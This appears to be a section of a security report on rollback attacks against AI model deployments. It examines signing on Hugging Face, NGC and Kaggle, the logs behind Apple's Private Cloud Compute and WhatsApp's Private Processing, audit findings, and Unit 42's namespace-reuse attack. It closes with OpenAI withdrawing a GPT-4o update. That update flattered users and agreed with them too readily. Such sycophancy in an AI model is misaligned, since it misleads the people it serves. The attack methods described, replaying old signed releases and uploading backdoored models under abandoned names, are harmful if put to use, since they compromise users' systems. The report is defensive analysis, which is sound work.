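With 64 simultaneous requests, the server's total output fell by less than 3%, although each user waited 16% longer for an answer to begin. With a single request, output fell by 15%, but a busy commercial service would probably be closer to the first case. The test used a small model on one processor, so it didn't measure the slowdown for a model spread over many processors. The largest models would also take longer to start, because the server has to hash their weights first.

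## Deployed logs and recorded incidents

Apple and Meta run AI services in which a user's phone checks an attested server against a log before sending it any data. Publishers of open models have started signing their releases, and some record the signatures in a public log. These checks can catch software or a model that the publisher never released, but whether they would stop an old release is much less clear.

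### Which publishers sign their models

Hugging Face has long offered commit signing, in which publishers sign each change to a model's files with a key they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of models used it, but that figure is dated. It comes from studies published in 2023 and 2024, before Sigstore released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool. Few publishers added voluntary signatures on the Python Package Index, where Python programmers share code. Users couldn't verify many of the signatures that existed, and the maintainers dropped the feature. Maven Central, a large repository of Java packages, avoids the problem by requiring signatures.

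NVIDIA helped develop Sigstore's tool, and according to CoSAI, every model it has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has a signature in OpenSSF's format. One of the editors of CoSAI's guidance works for NVIDIA, but users can check the claim by looking for the signatures.

A model signed in this format may have no log entry. The format also accepts ordinary keys and certificates, and the signature file then contains only the public key or the certificates, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. Counting signed models could therefore overstate how many a monitor can follow in a public log.

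Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, has tried signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a system in which publishers upload a model as usual and the hub signs it in the background, using the identity of the uploader's account. Sigstore's log records every signing, and the hub displays a "signed" status. OpenSSF writes that it integrated the format into both NGC and Kaggle, but also calls the Kaggle work a prototype and an experiment. In April 2025, Red Hat mentioned integration with Hugging Face only as a future possibility.

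These figures can't be combined into an adoption rate because the 2% concerns an older kind of signature, the NGC figure covers one company's models, and the Kaggle system was a trial. To estimate protection against rollback, researchers would need to know how often users' software verifies the signature and checks the version.

The standard command for verifying a signed model detects changes to the model's files but doesn't check its version. In Red Hat's demonstration, the user signs a Granite language model and deletes its configuration file, and the command then reports a mismatch. The command's inputs are the model's folder, the signature file, the signer's expected identity and the service that vouches for that identity. If an attacker replaced both the folder and the signature file with those of an older release from the same signer, verification would succeed.

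A hub can give one user version 3 and everyone else version 5 despite public logging, because both versions have genuine log entries. Google therefore overstates the log's protection when it writes that public logging "ensures that split-view attacks are not possible" and that every user gets exactly the same model.

### What the industry guidance leaves out

CoSAI sorts organisations into three levels of maturity. At level 1, a signature ties a model's files to their creator. Level 2 adds signed links between a model and the models or other components it depends on. At level 3, the publisher also signs structured statements about how the model was made and what properties it has, so that software can check them against an organisation's policy.

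An organisation could reach level 3 and still accept an old model. The links at level 2 can show that version 5 was built on version 3, but the signature on version 3 can't include information about version 5, which didn't exist when version 3 was signed. A level 3 organisation could set a minimum version number in its policy, but CoSAI's example policy bans an unsafe file format, and an old model might well comply with that.

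CoSAI's advice on mixed levels could help an attacker. Because some partners provide only basic signatures, CoSAI says that a more advanced system must "gracefully degrade" its checks when it uses their models. Suppose the publisher in the five-version example started signing version numbers with version 4. A system that checks version numbers only when they are present would reject version 4 if it were offered in place of version 5, but would accept version 3, which has no signed number. To close this gap, the system has to record that this publisher now signs version numbers and reject any model from it that lacks one.

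### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute runs the Apple Intelligence features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple commits to recording measurements of all the code on these servers in an append-only log. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a logged release can read it. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. Until then, a device may rely on a release that outsiders can identify but can't inspect.

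The commitment covers code, but it is less clear whether the log also identifies the model weights. Apple says that code and model files have the same integrity protection, which should stop someone from altering the weights on a server but does not provide a public record of which weights the server uses. A list of topics in Apple's security guide, captured by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, mentions "cloud-distributed assets" that help manage a running server's behaviour. If the weights reach the server this way, the log entry for a software release might not identify them unless Apple also logs their digests.

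An older release would satisfy the rule that Apple describes. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the rule as a formula. A device accepts a server program B if

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L,

where m(B) is the program's measurement, L is the set of logged releases and ∧ means "and". L only grows, so an old release always meets this condition. To refuse it, the device needs a further condition, such as

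m(B) ∈ Cₜ,

where Cₜ is the set of releases that Apple still authorises at time t. Unlike L, this set can shrink.

Apple may well enforce such a condition. It also approves the code for each server, so an intruder in a data centre might not be able to start an old release. But Apple, or someone who controlled its approval system, could approve an old release. The device would then have to detect the rollback without relying on Apple's approval.

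Husain and Nguyen built a small simulation to show how little the basic rule tells a client. They put two server programs in a log and had each process 27 photographs. One program secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data for a photograph, and the researchers could use it to rebuild a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly. The client accepted both programs, and their processed pictures were byte-for-byte identical.

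The researchers were studying privacy, but a logged release with a known security hole would pass the same way. The simulation doesn't reproduce Apple's service or show that Apple keeps users' photographs. Its log never grew, so it also didn't test what happens when someone gives a device an old copy of the log.

### Who checks Apple's log

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes Mac software that outsiders can use to list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download each release and start it in a virtual machine. Apple also pays for reports of security flaws, including up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. A rollback to a logged release wouldn't fit that category, because the old code is attested, but Apple says it will consider any issue with a significant impact on privacy.

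These tools can't reveal a split or outdated view of the log by themselves, because detecting one normally requires parties other than the log's operator, as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out. Users can use their own devices to view records of the servers' software and could compare these records with the researchers' copy of the log, but few are likely to.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports further limits to what outsiders can verify. Apple releases only part of the source code, and nobody can rebuild the released programs from it to confirm that the two match. The source code contains a check on the signature of a token that authorises a device, but when the researchers overwrote this signature with zeros, the server still processed the request, so the check was apparently switched off. A version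 check in published code would therefore not prove that the servers use it.

The servers did enforce a time limit on at least one credential. When the researchers changed the expiry date that a Mac had stored for an old access token, the service still rejected the token. This test did not cover the freshness of models.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that the service used the same model in all their experiments from December 2025 to early March 2026, although a new model was announced in January. A company may announce a model long before using it, so this isn't evidence of a freeze attack. Outsiders could tell from the answers alone that the model hadn't changed, but not whether it should have. A log of authorised model versions, with the date each takes effect, would let them check.

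In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only record of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent hardware vendors. This makes a false attestation harder to produce, but a rollback doesn't require one. Apple alone approves the software, and if it approved an old release, both vendors' hardware would correctly confirm that the old release was running. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

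### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Private Processing lets WhatsApp users summarise unread messages or get writing suggestions without showing the messages to Meta, by running language models in trusted execution environments. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the phone compares a server's measurements with a log kept by another company, currently Cloudflare. Meta can't rewrite this log by itself, whereas Apple publishes its own log.

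The log covers model weights as well as programs, and Meta includes the weights among the items that it can't secretly replace. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that Meta classes programs and revocation lists as "auditable" but models as "private". This presumably means the log contains a model's digest while Meta keeps the weights to itself. If the digests are visible, a monitor could notice that an old model was back in use but couldn't test it for weaknesses.

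Cloudflare also logs hashes of the prompts given to the models, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), an independent assessment of the message-summary feature. Those hashes help because an operator can undo a safety fix without changing the weights. If Meta had fixed a weakness by adding a sentence to the system prompt, restoring the old prompt would bring the weakness back while the model's digest stayed the same.

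Meta's servers can also refuse old releases, since they check for expiry and revocation. These checks need a reliable clock, and a dishonest data-centre operator could give the servers the wrong time. Meta solves this problem in three steps.

1. When a server starts, it gets the current time from an authenticated network service.
2. A counter in the AMD processor then measures how much time has passed. The surrounding system can't influence this counter.
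3. The server adds the elapsed time to the starting time and uses the result to check expiry dates and revocations.

This protects against the wrong-clock problem described for The Update Framework. But if a release is still valid when its replacement comes out, Meta would have to revoke it. An attacker who could replay an old revocation list could still use the release, unless the list had expired.

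### What auditors found in Private Processing

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 problems found in a 12-week review, eight of them rated high. Several would make a rollback easier. The right-hand column gives each problem's likely consequence for rollback, which was not the review's main subject.

| Finding | Severity | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation lacks a guarantee of freshness | High | An attacker replays an old report |
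| Nobody checks the reported firmware version against the processor's certificate | High | Old firmware passes as new |
| Outsiders can't reproduce the server's software image | High | Reviewers can't match a logged digest to the source code |
| Verification of private items may fail silently | Low | A server loads a model despite a failed check |
| Log entries don't expire | Informational | An old release stays acceptable |
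| The log relies on one honest party | Informational | That party shows someone a false or outdated log |

The finding about expiry is the most relevant to rollback, yet it has the lowest rating. An old release isn't necessarily dangerous, so the low rating may be reasonable for a general security review. It would be less reasonable after Meta had fixed a serious flaw, because an attacker could still use any logged release that contained it.

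The firmware finding shows how a missing comparison can defeat a good protection. AMD's processor derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware, so older firmware produces a different key with its own certificate. But a client that doesn't compare the version number in the report with the certificate could accept old firmware as new. The go-tuf client had a similar flaw, as it ignored the version number it had stored.

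Meta has since described expiry checks, so it appears to have addressed at least that finding. Meta would also need Cloudflare's help to create a false log, which provides some separation. Both audits date from August 2025, so an assessment of the current system would have to repeat the relevant tests. It should include an attempt to start a server with an old, logged model after Meta has replaced it.

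### Why few reported attacks prove little

Meiklejohn and colleagues collect many examples of attacks on the model supply chain. Researchers found over a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, and attackers also set up accounts that imitated well-known organisations. ByteDance reportedly dismissed an intern for interfering with a training run. None of their examples involves an attacker restoring an old version of a model.

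This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because most of them would probably stay hidden. Let p be the chance that any one rollback becomes public. If there have been N independent attacks, the chance that none has become public is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of being publicly reported, the probability that 50 attacks produce no public reports is about 61%. If the chance were 50%, the probability of no reports after even ten attacks would be only about 0.1%. Nobody knows the real reporting rate, but there are good reasons to expect it to be low.

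Malware scanners look for dangerous code, so they are unlikely to flag a rolled-back model, which consists of the publisher's own files. Model-signing tools don't record which version a device or server loads. Even an operator who finds an old model may blame a failed update or a badly configured server and never look for an attacker.

Real attacks may also be rare because few users verify signatures, so an attacker doesn't need an old signed version. Rollback will become more attractive if signature checks become common, so the lack of reported cases so far is a poor guide to how common the attack will be.

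### Downgrading Windows

In August 2024, Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, demonstrated a rollback attack on ordinary software by replacing parts of a fully updated Windows computer with older versions. He took control of the list of file changes that Windows Update carries out during a restart. The older files were genuine Microsoft files, but they brought back security holes that Microsoft had already fixed. Windows still reported that it was up to date.

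The most useful lesson for model logs is that an attacker could hide a rollback from any log that relies on a device's own update records, as that false report shows.

The comparison has limits. Leviev's main attack required administrator rights on the computer, while a hub can roll back a model for users without access to their computers. Windows also has many separate components, and an attacker can choose an old version of just the one that contains a useful flaw. Model weights usually change as a whole, so restoring one weakness also brings back the old version's other behaviour, which users might notice. Finally, Microsoft publishes lists of the flaws that each update fixes, whereas an attacker exploiting an old model often has to experiment to find which attacks work.

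### Taking over an abandoned model name

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another way to make users load the wrong model, which it calls Model Namespace Reuse. Models on Hugging Face have names of the form Author/ModelName. When an author deleted their account, someone else could register the same author name and upload any files under the old model name.

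The problem was easy to overlook when an author had transferred a model to a new account before deleting the old account. Hugging Face redirected requests for the old name to the new location, so programs that used the old name kept working. Once an attacker registered the old name, the redirection stopped and those programs received the attacker's model, without any interruption or change to their code.

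Unit 42 tested the attack on two cloud services. It registered abandoned names under which Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered models, then uploaded models containing code that opened a connection back to the researchers. Deploying these models gave the researchers access to the environment in which they ran on both services. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register. After it reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors no longer exist, and now blocks their deployment.

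The attacker supplies new files that the original publisher never signed, so this isn't a rollback. Requiring the publisher's signature would block these files but not a rolled-back model. Unit 42 recommends pinning each model to an exact revision, which stops both attacks.

An attacker could, however, use an abandoned account name for a rollback. Suppose the publisher in the running example releases versions 1 to 3 under one account, then moves the model to a new account and publishes versions 4 and 5 there. If the publisher deletes the old account, an attacker can register its name and upload version 3 with the original signature. A program that still uses the old name and expects the signer of version 3 will accept it. Unit 42 didn't test this variant.

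Automatic signing could introduce a related weakness. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub vouches for the uploader's account when it signs a model. If a hub identified accounts only by name and let new users register deleted names, an attacker could register a publisher's deleted name and obtain a signature that appeared to come from that publisher. The log would record it, but the original publisher would probably have stopped watching for that name. The hub could prevent this by never reissuing a name or by including a permanent account number in the signed identity.

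### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A useful log must also show when a return to an older model is legitimate. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and the next day began returning users to the previous version. The company said the full return took about 24 hours.

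OpenAI's reversal of the update would have looked much like a rollback attack to an outside monitor that only compared the model's answers, because the behaviour changed when the update arrived and changed back a few days later. OpenAI publicly explained that it had reverted the model deliberately, but a monitor can't check an explanation automatically, and an attacker with access to the company's systems wouldn't publish one.

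A log could have recorded the decision in a form that a monitor can check. In this example, d_A is the digest of the earlier model, d_B is the digest of the update, and the version numbers are invented.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| Before the update | Version 7 has digest d_A |
| 25 April | Version 8 has digest d_B and replaces version 7 |
| 27 April | Version 8 uses a new system prompt, with the prompt's digest |
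| 28 April | OpenAI withdraws version 8, with the reason and the names or roles of those who approved the decision |
| 28 April | Version 9 has digest d_A and replaces version 8 within 24 hours |

The last two entries must appear before the first server switches back. Otherwise an attacker could restore the old model and add an explanation only after someone noticed. Several people should have to sign the withdrawal, so that one stolen account isn't enough to authorise it.

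The 24-hour limit matters because OpenAI couldn't switch every server at once. During those 24 hours, a monitor should accept both d_A and d_B. After that, a server still reporting d_B would be running a withdrawn model. The entries should also state which products they cover, since a company may offer one version in its chat service and another to programmers.

A log of decisions would still need evidence from the servers, such as attestation reports with the digest of the loaded weights and the system prompt. A monitor could then evaluate the same digest differently depending on the date. For example, a server reporting d_A on 26 April, after the update had replaced that version everywhere, should have triggered an alert, but d_A was the correct digest on 30 April.
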